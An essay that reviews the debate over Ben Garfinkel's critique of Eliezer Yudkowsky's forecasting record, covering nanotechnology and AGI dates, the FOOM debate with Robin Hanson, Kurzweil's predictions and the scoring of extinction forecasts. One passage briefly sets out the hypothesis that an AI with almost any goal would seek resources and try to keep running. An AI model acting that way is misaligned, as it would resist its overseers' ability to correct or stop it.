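# Judging Yudkowsky's forecasts against his contemporaries': the reply to Garfinkel's track-record argument

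## Garfinkel's case for giving Yudkowsky's estimates no extra weight

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has argued for about two decades that a machine much more intelligent than people would, by default, kill everyone. He helped found the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff work on how humanity might safely get through the arrival of AI smarter than people. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to spread the worry, especially among effective altruists, who try to find out where money and effort do the most good. On 19 June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that Yudkowsky's past predictions about technology give little reason to trust his present ones more than other people's.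 Several readers replied that the old predictions compare well with what others were predicting at the time.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. To defer is to move one's own view or actions towards someone else's because of who holds the view, and not because of the arguments given. A reader who raises her credence in human extinction from AI from 5% to 40% has deferred if she did so because Yudkowsky puts the figure near 100%, but not if she was persuaded by studying his reasoning. Garfinkel does not object to deference in general. He wrote that if he had ten hours to work out whether some application of nanotechnology could work, he would not want to ignore the people who had already thought about it.

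Garfinkel wrote the essay because of Yudkowsky's LessWrong post of 1 April 2022, "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". The post was serious, although some readers took it for an April Fool's joke. A reply on the same site, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarises it as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because aligning an AI (getting it to pursue what its makers intend) is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan; that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival; and that the way to do so is to adopt a mindset Yudkowsky calls "dying with dignity". The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts for about as much as a rise from 9% to 50%, since each multiplies the odds by roughly ten. Yudkowsky was therefore not recommending surrender, although many readers thought he was.

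Garfinkel thought the post contained few substantial arguments, and he could not imagine it having nearly as large an impact under another author's name. A MIRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. Another commenter wondered how many of the people now sharing Yudkowsky's view had read those exchanges, which were very long and had no summaries. Even people who read the arguments on both sides can still defer to Yudkowsky on how to weigh them.

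Garfinkel argues that, on AI risk, people should not defer to Yudkowsky more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. He told one commenter that he was not arguing for ignoring Yudkowsky, whose arguments he thinks are well worth reading. He also notes that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has often warned against it. He suggests that averaging the views of smart people who have studied the question would be a better policy, though still a flawed one, since people who already fear AI are more likely to study it. His own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was a low to mid single-digit percentage, though it fluctuated a lot. He called that "still extremely high". The gap between such a figure and near-certainty matters to him because it affects which risks get funded, how anxious newcomers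 become, and whether outsiders see the field as a cult.

### Two predictions that failed

Garfinkel gives six examples, and he regards two as fairly clear-cut because events have settled them.

One forecast concerns molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build objects atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought the technology could destroy the planet and that someone would almost certainly misuse it deliberately. He believed civilisation would end in either superintelligence or extinction, so superintelligence had to come before nanotechnology. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI. The institute originally aimed to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work).

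Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the essay and, according to the MIRI employee, 17 when he wrote most of it. Another commenter compared citing the essay to digging up someone's high-school essay on communism, and admitted to having held some opinions of similar quality early on, such as that any given nuclear plant was quite likely to explode within the year. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

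Garfinkel raised the matter of age himself, and he rejects the comparison with a bad school essay. A teenager's opinion on nuclear power usually comes from other people. Yudkowsky formed an unusual view after a great deal of thought, then founded an organisation and spent years working on it, which very few people do at that age. The view also closely resembles his present one, since both assign an unusually high probability to near-term doom from a new technology. One commenter remarked that if Yudkowsky may disavow his mistakes, everyone else may too. The MIRI employee drew the opposite lesson from Yudkowsky's decision to act on his view, arguing that a student who holds an alarming belief and does nothing about it comes off worse than one who acts. That may be so, but acting on a belief does not make it more accurate, and Garfinkel is trying to measure accuracy.

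Yudkowsky's wording also allows a milder reading. He applied "virtual certainty" to misuse, and the MIRI employee pointed out that predicting some misuse is a more moderate claim than predicting misuse on the scale of extinction. The technology never came, so the forecast was wrong about the date, but its claim about the danger was never tested.

One commenter also objected that survival cannot count against a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be around to score the forecast if it came true. The reply was an example in which your friend Eli is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb, with an even chance of going off each minute. After only ten minutes without an explosion, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that he was right from 99% to about 9%. If you are both still alive after twelve hours, you have little reason to believe him about the next bomb. The commenter largely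 conceded. The objection barely applies to the nanotechnology case anyway, because Yudkowsky allowed for many rounds of "nanowar-and-regrowth" before extinction, and the survivors of those would have noticed that the technology had arrived.

The other clear-cut example is a forecast from about 2001 that the institute's "final stage AI" would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel cites it alongside other documents from the same project. According to its foreword, Flare, a programming language for writing the AI, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. By 2005, Yudkowsky was suggesting on a page for potential recruits that his theory of AI at the time might let the project get by with fewer people, as long as they were brilliant. As far as Garfinkel could tell, not much came of this work, though he admits that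 he had only skimmed or not properly read some of the technical papers.

Defenders quote the sentence after the forecast, which calls it "only a guess" and heavily dependent on funding. One of them thought the range sounded more like a 70% interval than a 90% one, and that AGI by 2020 was not a crazy prediction in 2000. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, found the premise of Flare ludicrous even then but recalled that almost no effort went into it. Branwen also argued that the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, does not refute the old papers, because Yudkowsky had never said other methods could not work, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they did. Garfinkel replied that nobody had built anything significant on those papers in a decade and a half.

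The hedge makes the date easier to defend than the method. Even the MIRI employee, who disputed most of the essay, thought it "very dumb" to expect the institute's first untested idea to lead to AGI. The page for recruits is also harder to excuse than the forecast, because Yudkowsky was about 25 by then and his disavowals do not extend to 2005.

### Positions that Yudkowsky still holds

Garfinkel calls the next three examples somewhat disputable. By 2022, nobody had shown these views to be wrong, but he objects that Yudkowsky held them with more confidence than the arguments supported.

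In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how sudden and local AI progress would be and how much computing power it would need, in what is now known as the FOOM debate. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team with some deep insights would write an AI that could reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion would follow without much computing power. According to Garfinkel, when Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky allowed that economic output might rise by a factor of 10²⁰ in not much more than a week. Sustained for a year, that would be growth of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ per cent.

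Garfinkel partly qualifies this in a footnote. Hanson supplied the number, and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right" except at the tail end, once the AI has nanotechnology. Before that, he expected some years of progress up to a critical point, and then two to six orders of magnitude. Garfinkel thinks ten orders of magnitude with a lag would still be a very extreme prediction, which is fair, but Yudkowsky didn't volunteer the headline figure.

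Garfinkel wanted very strong reasons for a forecast of that size, but he found the ones that stood out to him weak: a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, the brain does not look all that complicated next to an operating system, a small difference in architecture seems to separate people from chimpanzees, and natural selection, a simple process, was enough to produce the human mind. He accepted the point about the genome's size but not the conclusion drawn from it. Ten million lines of code might in principle be enough to train a system as able as a given person, but the training might still require enormous computing power, in which case the bottleneck would be hardware rather than insight.

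One commenter called Yudkowsky's position approximately correct. The MIRI employee also still expected a large, sharp jump, but granted that Yudkowsky had put too much probability on clean, understandable designs and too little on brute force, and so had probably underestimated how much computing AGI would need. (Whether Hanson did any better is a separate question.)

Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, but Garfinkel thinks the arguments for AI risk in that period had gaps too large to justify that estimate. In his reading, they depended on a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI within days to months, and many researchers have since stopped finding the case for one compelling. The commenter who had defended the FOOM position replied that the arguments were tight, that it mattered little whether the jump took one week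 or four years, and that 50% was if anything too low.

In reply, Garfinkel cited a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan in which Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability among the premises from which the danger follows. He also cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which gave the arguments their best-known form and spends two chapters on fast takeoff and its consequences before it turns to what goals an AI might have. The commenter then agreed that a takeoff lasting between a week and ten years is a core premise. That range is far wider than days to months, so they disagreed partly about what "fast" means.

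The coherence arguments draw on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. If an agent can rank any two gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and satisfies two more technical conditions (continuity and independence), then it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind at the start of an introductory talk in 2016. One argument from coherence to AI risk is that an intelligent AI will be more coherent than people are, so it will look to us as if it is maximising a utility function, so it will seek power and resources as means to almost any goal, and that this will end in doom.

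Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had argued that this route fails because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the theorem alone gives no reason to expect the dangerous kind. Garfinkel relied on this criticism, and Shah then qualified it in the comments. Shah thought listeners to the 2016 talk would probably come away with the faulty argument, but that Yudkowsky might have been giving a shortened version of a better one. In that argument, people will build AIs to achieve things, such AIs will probably work by having separate beliefs and goals, and if the goals are bad, the same drive for resources makes them lethal. The MIRI employee went further and called Garfinkel's verdict on coherence arguments completely wrong.

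Since Yudkowsky stands by all three positions, they count against him only for readers who already think he overrated them. Garfinkel more or less concedes this when he tells readers to disregard the example of the early risk arguments if they think his criticisms of those arguments are unfair.

Garfinkel's last example is that, as far as he knows, Yudkowsky has never publicly taken this record into account. At least one commenter agreed. Others pointed to the disavowals and to a series of essays, about 20,000 words in total, in which Yudkowsky dissects his early errors under titles such as "The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Garfinkel knew of such writing but recalled it as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to become worried about misaligned AI, whereas he was looking for something like an admission that Yudkowsky had spent years expecting extinction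 from nanotechnology, had been wrong, and had changed how he forecasts as a result. One commenter cited a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky quotes his own dates from 1999, and read it as a plain admission of error, while granting that the passage is obscure.

The defenders have the stronger argument on the disputed positions. Yudkowsky cannot honestly list views he still holds among his mistakes, so the complaint can apply only to nanotechnology and the early AGI forecast.

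### How Garfinkel chose the examples

Garfinkel headed his list "some cherry-picked examples" and said that a fuller survey would surely give a more positive impression. He defended this selection because Yudkowsky is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. Garfinkel was open about cherry-picking, but readers still can't judge from his list how far to change their minds. Six failures picked from 25 years of writing are evidence that Yudkowsky is unusually biased only if a similar search through someone else's writing would turn up less. One commenter was confident they could write a more damning post about any other central figure in effective altruism.

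In reflections added after the discussion, Garfinkel called it a significant oversight not to have explained his method. A few years earlier he had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing-list threads on the history of the field. He got the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and that the older beliefs had proved false. When "Death with Dignity" appeared, he wrote down the first examples that came to mind. He then realised that he could not show these to be Yudkowsky's guiding beliefs, and that with more thought he would probably have found some favourable cases. He did not want to spend the time a proper audit would take, so he dropped the claim that the examples were representative and added warnings. A commenter noted that "at each stage" has little support, because the two examples that carry real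 evidential weight both come from the same very early stage.

Garfinkel also conceded that it would be fair to call his central thesis "importantly under-supported", because he had never weighed Yudkowsky's bad predictions against the two obvious reasons for giving his views extra weight: Yudkowsky has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone, and he developed many of the original arguments. Garfinkel thought he should have either defended that comparison or offered the essay only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He would restate his point about takeoff to say only that very high confidence in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the 2000s, before its proponents had answered the case for a slow one. He might leave out the coherence example altogether. In the original essay, he had put the chance that he would want to correct something at about 50%.

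Garfinkel still holds that Yudkowsky's record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. He maintains that deference to Yudkowsky still shapes many people's views, and that the resulting alarm does harm if it is mistaken. He mentions the possibility that at least one frightened person will do something drastic. He also does not think that being first to an idea makes someone the best judge of it. The first physicist to take the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics seriously would not necessarily be the best person to ask today whether it is true, and people can be early simply because they are too confident.

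He also thinks Yudkowsky's influence has probably been very good for the world, but he refuses to count it as a reason for deference. If Yudkowsky had written everything but published nothing, and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, his beliefs would be exactly as reliable as they are now. One commenter was not quite persuaded, arguing that Yudkowsky chose to publish those ideas because he judged them important, and that good judgement about what is important belongs in his record too.

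## The reply that a record must be compared with what others said

Garfinkel listed what Yudkowsky got wrong without asking how other people would have done on the same questions. A forecaster can make large mistakes and still be the best guide available if everyone else was further from the truth. Several readers of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* defended Yudkowsky this way. The most forceful ranked him in the world's top ten, and arguably first, among people one might defer to about the risks of AGI, arguing that nobody else who had discussed the subject for twenty years had a similarly good record.

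This commenter compared Yudkowsky to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. According to the commenter, Szilard foresaw, several years before anyone else, an atomic bomb that would endanger all of humanity, and nobody thinks less of that warning because he also wrongly expected the Nazis to win the war.

The commenter's claim was weaker for shorter periods. The commenter thought Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman had done about as well as Yudkowsky over the last ten years, and that perhaps a dozen people had done somewhat better over the last five. According to a note added to a parallel comment, Bostrom was probably slightly ahead even over the full twenty years.

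In the same comment, the commenter calls Yudkowsky overconfident, "not just now but historically", and complains that he is arrogant, explains some of his views badly and seems biased towards pessimism. The commenter advises readers to take from him the idea that humanity is probably doomed, but not the 99% figure. The commenter and Garfinkel therefore agree that Yudkowsky is overconfident but disagree about whether his old predictions are a good argument against him.

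Another reader had seen no good predictions in the thread and asked what they were, quoting a line of Yudkowsky's from 1999: "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020". (A seed AI is one that improves its own design.) The same line put nanotechnological war before 2015. The commenter replied that the part about AI was a good prediction. The commenter was writing 24 years later and expected AGI in the 2020s. They reasoned that a median of 2020 probably left about a 30% chance for that decade and perhaps 15% for 2025 to 2030, while almost everyone else in 1999 would have said 0% and the more careful might have said 1%.

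### What other people believed in the 1990s

Gwern Branwen supported the comparison with an account of how AI researchers used to think. They thought AGI was centuries away, but Branwen was more struck by their ignorance of two basic ideas. One is the orthogonality thesis, that a mind of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. The other is that an agent with almost any goal will seek resources and try to keep running. Even on SL4, a mailing list Branwen calls the fringe of the fringe in AI alarmism, plenty of people thought that any AI would be friendly automatically, as if human values were a law of physics. Branwen thinks older figures such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber take no interest in safety because they similarly expect our machine successors to be like us, only better.

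Branwen had followed Yudkowsky only since about 2003 and gave no citations for any of this, so the account is testimony rather than a survey. Branwen also left out that Yudkowsky shared the error for a time. Another commenter pointed to a mailing-list exchange from December 1998 in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligence choose its own morality, and Bostrom told him that a highly intelligent system need not be moral.

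A retrospective by Holden Karnofsky gives Branwen's argument some support. Karnofsky, who later oversaw large grants for work on AI risk, did not think in 2007 that there was a problem. According to Branwen's summary, he had assumed that the experts had strong arguments against the worry and hadn't bothered to publish them, but when he moved to San Francisco he found that they had not begun to think about it. Garfinkel agreed that the retrospective supported Branwen, but did not see why it should lead anyone to defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates more than to Karnofsky's.

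Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued more generally that if nobody could write a similar essay about another thinker, it is almost always because that thinker never made any big claims, largely for lack of the early insights. He wrote that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that hindsight makes it hard to see how many foolish things other people would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

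Ngo also noticed that some people report the probability their own model gives, while others first adjust it for disagreement. Suppose two researchers have identical models that give an event a 90% chance. One reports 90%, while the other reports 40% because many colleagues disagree. If the event does not happen, the second researcher looks like the better forecaster, even though both reasoned about the question in the same way. Ngo suspects that Yudkowsky usually reports his own model's probability while others report an adjusted one.

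This is a fair warning against comparing a bold thinker with someone who made no forecasts. But it only explains why pioneers have errors on their records, and those errors still count. To know whether Yudkowsky's successes outweigh his errors, we need some way of adding them up.

### Scoring one forecaster against another

Rohin Shah said that he judges someone's beliefs by how reasonable they were, "taking into account what other people thought" at the time, rather than by calculating a score. A calculation is still useful here because it shows which facts the comparison depends on.

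The logarithmic score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who was certain of the truth scores ln(1) = 0. Someone who gave it 50% scores −0.69, and someone who gave it 1% scores −4.61. A forecaster who gave it no chance at all scores minus infinity. The relative score of forecaster A against forecaster B is the difference between the two:

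ln(p_A) − ln(p_B) = ln(p_A / p_B)

If A and B gave the same probability, the relative score is zero, so neither earns credit for a prediction they both made. Scores from several questions can be added, provided that each probability takes account of the answers already known. For a reader who starts by trusting A and B equally, a total of 1.15 means that the evidence favours A by a factor of e^1.15, or about three to one.

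Suppose, for illustration, that AGI arrives between 2025 and 2030, and that in 1999 Yudkowsky gave this a 15% chance while a thoughtful contemporary gave it 1%. His log score gains ln(15) = 2.71 over the contemporary's. This already accounts for his expecting AGI too early, since any probability he placed on the years before 2025 reduced what he could place on 2025 to 2030. Suppose also that he gave a 20% chance that molecular nanotechnology would not exist by 2010, and the contemporary gave 95%. He loses 1.56, which leaves a net gain of 1.15. The table shows how the total changes when one of these assumptions changes.

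| Assumption | AGI question | Nanotechnology question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +2.71 | −1.56 | +1.15 |
| Yudkowsky left only 5% for no nanotechnology | +2.71 | −2.94 | −0.24 |
| Yudkowsky gave only 5% to AGI in 2025–2030 | +1.61 | −1.56 | +0.05 |
| The contemporary gave 0.1% to AGI in 2025–2030 | +5.01 | −1.56 | +3.45 |
| AGI does not arrive in 2025–2030 | −0.15 | −1.56 | −1.71 |

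Nobody recorded any of these probabilities. Yudkowsky gave dates, and the commenter worked out the 15% by treating his "most realistic estimate" as a median, but Yudkowsky may have meant the single most likely year. With the other numbers held fixed, Yudkowsky comes out ahead only if he assigned a probability of more than about 6% to a world without nanotechnology in 2010. It is unclear whether he did, since he wrote "no later than 2010".

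It is also unclear which of his forecasts to score. The range he gave in about 2001 ended in 2020, so it leaves much less probability for the late 2020s than a median of 2020 does. If that later forecast left 5%, his advantage almost disappears. The commenter's reading is generous in another way, because Yudkowsky was predicting "transcendence", which is much more than AGI.

The choice of opponent matters as much. On nanotechnology, the natural comparison may be with Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea. Yudkowsky reported in 1999 that Drexler's ballpark figure was 2013. If Drexler gave even odds to no nanotechnology by 2010, Yudkowsky's loss against him is 0.92, not 1.56. The MIRI employee who commented on the essay made this comparison and judged Yudkowsky about as overconfident as the world's main authority, but added that following an authority who was also wrong is no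 general excuse. In *All of kokotajlod's Comments + Replies*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, accepts that Drexler and the young Yudkowsky were both probably wrong to think ordinary human science would achieve atomically precise manufacturing within our lifetimes.

Two questions are a tiny sample, and they came up because one side was looking for failures and the other for successes. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo described a more thorough test in which people holding each worldview, but knowing nothing about history, would bet on everything we now know about the past. They would win more when they were right and the others disagreed. This is close to a relative score over every question at once. Ngo thought the test was far too complicated to help in practice, and somebody would have to decide which bets each worldview implies.

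The defenders are therefore right that Garfinkel's list cannot show how good Yudkowsky's record is without a comparison with his contemporaries. But in their own comparison, Yudkowsky does better only on probabilities that they had to supply for him.

### Garfinkel's answer about people who are early

Garfinkel had used a survey of AI safety researchers to suggest that many of them now gave less weight to the catastrophe Yudkowsky described than they did when they entered the field. Branwen thought this overlooked a larger shift in the other direction. Hardly anyone took the danger seriously when Yudkowsky began, and on Branwen's account the organisations in the survey would not exist without him. Branwen argued that if a small shift away from an extreme view among those who hold it counts against Yudkowsky, the far larger number of people who have adopted that view must count in his favour.

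Garfinkel agreed that this movement was a positive part of the record, but he denied that it earned Yudkowsky many more points than the people who moved. He imagined a forecaster who, in 2020, put the chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years at 50%. After Russia invades Ukraine, most people raise their estimates, though they stay closer to 0% than to 50%. The early forecaster may have had a valuable insight that others missed. But 50% was not necessarily a better estimate than theirs, and Garfinkel thought the forecaster probably lacked the evidence to justify it.

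The five years passed without such a war. The imaginary forecaster scores −0.69, and someone who said 1% scores −0.01. This favours the 1% forecast by only about two to one, so a single outcome does little to show that 50% was unreasonable. The outcome does confirm that other people can move towards a forecaster who turns out to be further from the truth than they were.

Still, if a group's estimates keep rising as evidence comes in, the group probably started too low, and a person who was above it from the beginning deserves credit for being right about the direction. This doesn't settle how far the estimates should rise. Someone who moves from 1% to 10% has come closer to a person at 99% but still thinks that person is badly mistaken.

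Besides overconfidence, Garfinkel gives other reasons to doubt that pioneers are the best judges of their own ideas. They may be attached to their theories. And someone like Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed the worry and later changed his mind, has shown a sign of open-mindedness that someone who believed from the start has had no occasion to show. Garfinkel still thinks people should defer somewhat more to pioneers when all else is equal, but he claims that other evidence can outweigh this.

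In a side dispute about quantum mechanics, commenters disagreed about whether being right can excuse too much confidence. A former physicist who shares Yudkowsky's certainty about the many-worlds interpretation argued that if it is unambiguously correct, the people who said so most firmly deserve the most credit, just as they would for insisting that 5 + 5 = 10. Another commenter, who also accepts many-worlds, replied that if someone gives a coin a 0.999999999 probability of landing heads and it does, the sensible conclusion is that this person reasons badly or was joking.

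If a single toss lands heads, the overconfident person gets a logarithmic score of almost exactly 0, while sensible forecasters get −0.69. The first tails lowers the overconfident person's score by about 20.7 points, more than a sensible forecaster loses in 29 tosses. The logarithmic score therefore penalizes overconfidence severely, but only once there have been enough questions for the overconfident person to miss one. Yudkowsky's record has very few questions with clear answers, so a success on one of them is weak evidence that his confidence was justified.

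### What his warning about AI can prove

Defenders usually say Yudkowsky's great success was seeing the danger of AI when almost everyone else missed it. One commenter objected that this prediction has not come true in any clear sense. The commenter agreed with it, as many intelligent people now do, but a community finding a forecast reasonable is a poor substitute for the forecast coming true. Another participant made a similar point about many-worlds, saying it did not seem to be a matter of track record because there was nothing objective to check it against.

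The objection seriously weakens the comparison with Szilard. His reputation for foresight rests on the atomic bomb, which was first exploded in 1945. If physicists had come to agree with him but no one had yet built the bomb, his record would look much more like Yudkowsky's.

The same commenter then asked what the warning would show even if it were correct. Someone with a general bias towards thinking that one technology or another is about to destroy the world would spend more time than most looking for neglected dangers, and so would be more likely to find one. They may also be good at judging which dangers are worst while overestimating the probability of every one of them. Finding a real danger early therefore does little to show whether someone has this bias, though the false alarm about nanotechnology fits a biased person better than an unbiased one.

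The argument depends on the bias existing, and the commenter admitted that nanotechnology is only one data point. The MIRI employee counted two alarms in Yudkowsky's whole career, about nanotechnology and AI, and thought both technologies were among the main ways humanity could destroy itself. Two alarms are too few to establish a habit, but the argument only has to show that someone can spot the danger of AI and still exaggerate it. Yudkowsky's chief defender in the thread agrees that this is possible.

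### Forecasts that nobody survives to confirm

One commenter had objected that nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast of extinction. After the example of Eli and the bomb, the commenter accepted that survivors may trust such a forecaster less, but this still seemed unfair, because Yudkowsky never had any reason to bet on extinction from nanotechnology by 2010 when he could not have collected. The commenter wondered whether this loss of trust was simply a consequence of being honest in public about believing in doom.

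Suppose the true risk of extinction over some period is 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while a rival says 1%. If humanity survives, the accurate forecaster gets a logarithmic score of −0.69 and the rival gets −0.01, which is better. If humanity dies out, the rival's score would be −4.61, but no one would be alive to record it. The rival therefore does better in every recorded comparison. Forecasters ordinarily get the best expected logarithmic score by stating their honest probability, but one who cared only about recorded scores would always put the chance of extinction at zero. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, fails in the same way, because survivors will always find that extinction happened 0% of the time, whether forecasters gave it a 10% or a 90% chance.

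One argument that survival tells us nothing starts from the rule that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have after looking at the evidence. If she can look only when she has survived, she can see only one result, and seeing it should not change her credence. One commenter was willing to accept that conclusion. Another suspected that the rule does not apply to such cases, and described a factory that makes real bombs one day and perfect replicas the next. Only one real bomb in a million is a dud. You are touring the factory, without knowing which kind of day it is, when Eli drops the latest product on its ignition button and nothing happens.

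The odds that it was a replica day were even before the accident and, by Bayes' rule, are a million to one in favor afterwards. A visitor who refuses to learn from survival must still put the chance at 50%, which is very hard to believe.

So survivors can learn from being alive, even though the scoring is unfair to an accurate pessimist. How much they learn depends on how confident the forecast was and whether it had a date. If one person gave a 50% chance of extinction in some period and another gave almost none, surviving that period is evidence for the second forecast over the first by about two to one. If the first person had said 99%, the ratio would be about a hundred to one. Yudkowsky's present forecast is nearly that confident, but he has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", so surviving any particular year would not count heavily against it.

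## How Yudkowsky's record compares with Kurzweil's, Hanson's and AI researchers'

Few of Yudkowsky's forecasts came with both a date and a probability, so some critics doubt that he has a record to compare. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel points readers to an earlier post by Jotto, who forecasts on Metaculus, a website that scores numerical predictions once the answers are known. In spring 2022 Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users on Twitter for being slow to move their predicted dates for AI earlier. Jotto objected that Yudkowsky had entered no forecasts of his own. He argued that people have a forecasting record only if they register many unambiguous numerical forecasts in advance, and he compared Yudkowsky to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit each time the market falls.

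Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, complained that Jotto then shared Garfinkel's essay approvingly, although Garfinkel had judged Yudkowsky's failures as informally as Yudkowsky judges his own successes. Jotto replied that the essay wasn't a track record either, but that when someone without scored forecasts suggests he anticipates events well, critics may fairly point to things he seems to have got wrong. Bensinger also doubted that scores would settle much. He guessed that a hundred scored predictions about AI benchmarks would provide 1% to 10% of the evidence on how well someone reasons about AGI.

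Jotto is right that a vague forecast is easy to claim as a success afterwards, but it is also easy to call a failure. By his standard, hardly anyone in this dispute has a track record, including Hanson and Kurzweil. A looser standard can still be fair if applied equally to everyone.

Yudkowsky has made a few bets. He says he lost money betting that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, would improve more slowly than it did. He also bet Bryan Caplan $100 at even odds that the world will end by 2030. Those odds are weak evidence of his confidence, because he could never collect if he won.

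### Kurzweil on dates and computing power

Ray Kurzweil's date for AGI has held up better than Yudkowsky's early ones. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, and he repeated the date in books published in 2005 and 2024. Yudkowsky's early guesses were for 2020 or before. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, Kurzweil will have been closer, but neither man published a full set of probabilities, so nobody can measure how much more accurate his forecast was.

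Kurzweil reached his date by projecting when affordable computers would match the processing power of a brain. Yudkowsky argued several times during the FOOM debate that this method was wrong, because he expected the right algorithm to need far less hardware. One participant in the discussion of Jotto's post, otherwise sympathetic to Yudkowsky, judged that the people who forecast from comparisons with the brain had done remarkably well, and much better than Yudkowsky.

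The rest of Kurzweil's record is harder to assess. He has claimed that 86% of his predictions came true, which his admirers break down as 115 correct and 12 "essentially correct" out of 147. A blogger who checked a Wikipedia list cited in support of the claim counted 7% of its predictions as correct. One of the misses is a 2001 forecast that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

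Such a large gap comes mostly from how generously each grader reads a prediction. The percentages would rank forecasters poorly even if everyone graded alike. The same blogger gave Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan takes the cautious side of other people's rash bets. The failure of Kurzweil's many bold claims outside AI suggests that his habit of projecting exponential growth works much better for computers than for medicine, but it doesn't cancel his advantage over Yudkowsky on hardware.

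### Hanson and the FOOM debate

Hanson is the best person to compare with Yudkowsky, because they argued about the same questions at the same time. In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, reviewed about 700 pages of their exchanges from 2008 to 2013 in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. For each prediction that now had good evidence for or against it, 1a3orn asked which man's readers would have been more surprised by events. Working from one document made it harder to pick only the failures, although 1a3orn admits skimming some parts.

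| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| Will AI arrive before computer emulations of scanned human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Will it be easy to pass learned knowledge between AIs? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one AI project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
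| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a well-designed AI do without most of what people have learned? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough to reach AGI? | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done slightly better. Someone who gave great weight to Cyc might call it a draw, but 1a3orn thought computing power was the more important question.

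Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when "hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously", which describes what happened next quite well. In 2012 the makers of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months, a 65,000-fold increase.

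Yudkowsky has since attributed this to the limitations of researchers rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since nobody has shown that a 2008 desktop could not run such a mind. A commenter defended him by noting that a laptop can run a trained language model. 1a3orn replied that the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones, and that a mind that cannot keep learning is not what Yudkowsky had described. Either way, the next decade would have badly surprised anyone who relied on him in 2008.

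The overall tally is less secure. The two questions about sharing are nearly the same, so Hanson may get credit twice for one insight. Several commenters would also have given the first to Yudkowsky, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch. Models can be combined by averaging their parameters, but this generally works only if they started training from the same point.

Readers also pointed to statements by Hanson that look very bad now. He expected AIs to be able to use Cyc's database "well before" they could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models learn from enormous quantities of ordinary writing, without Cyc. A scorer who counted these as separate predictions could easily put Yudkowsky ahead.

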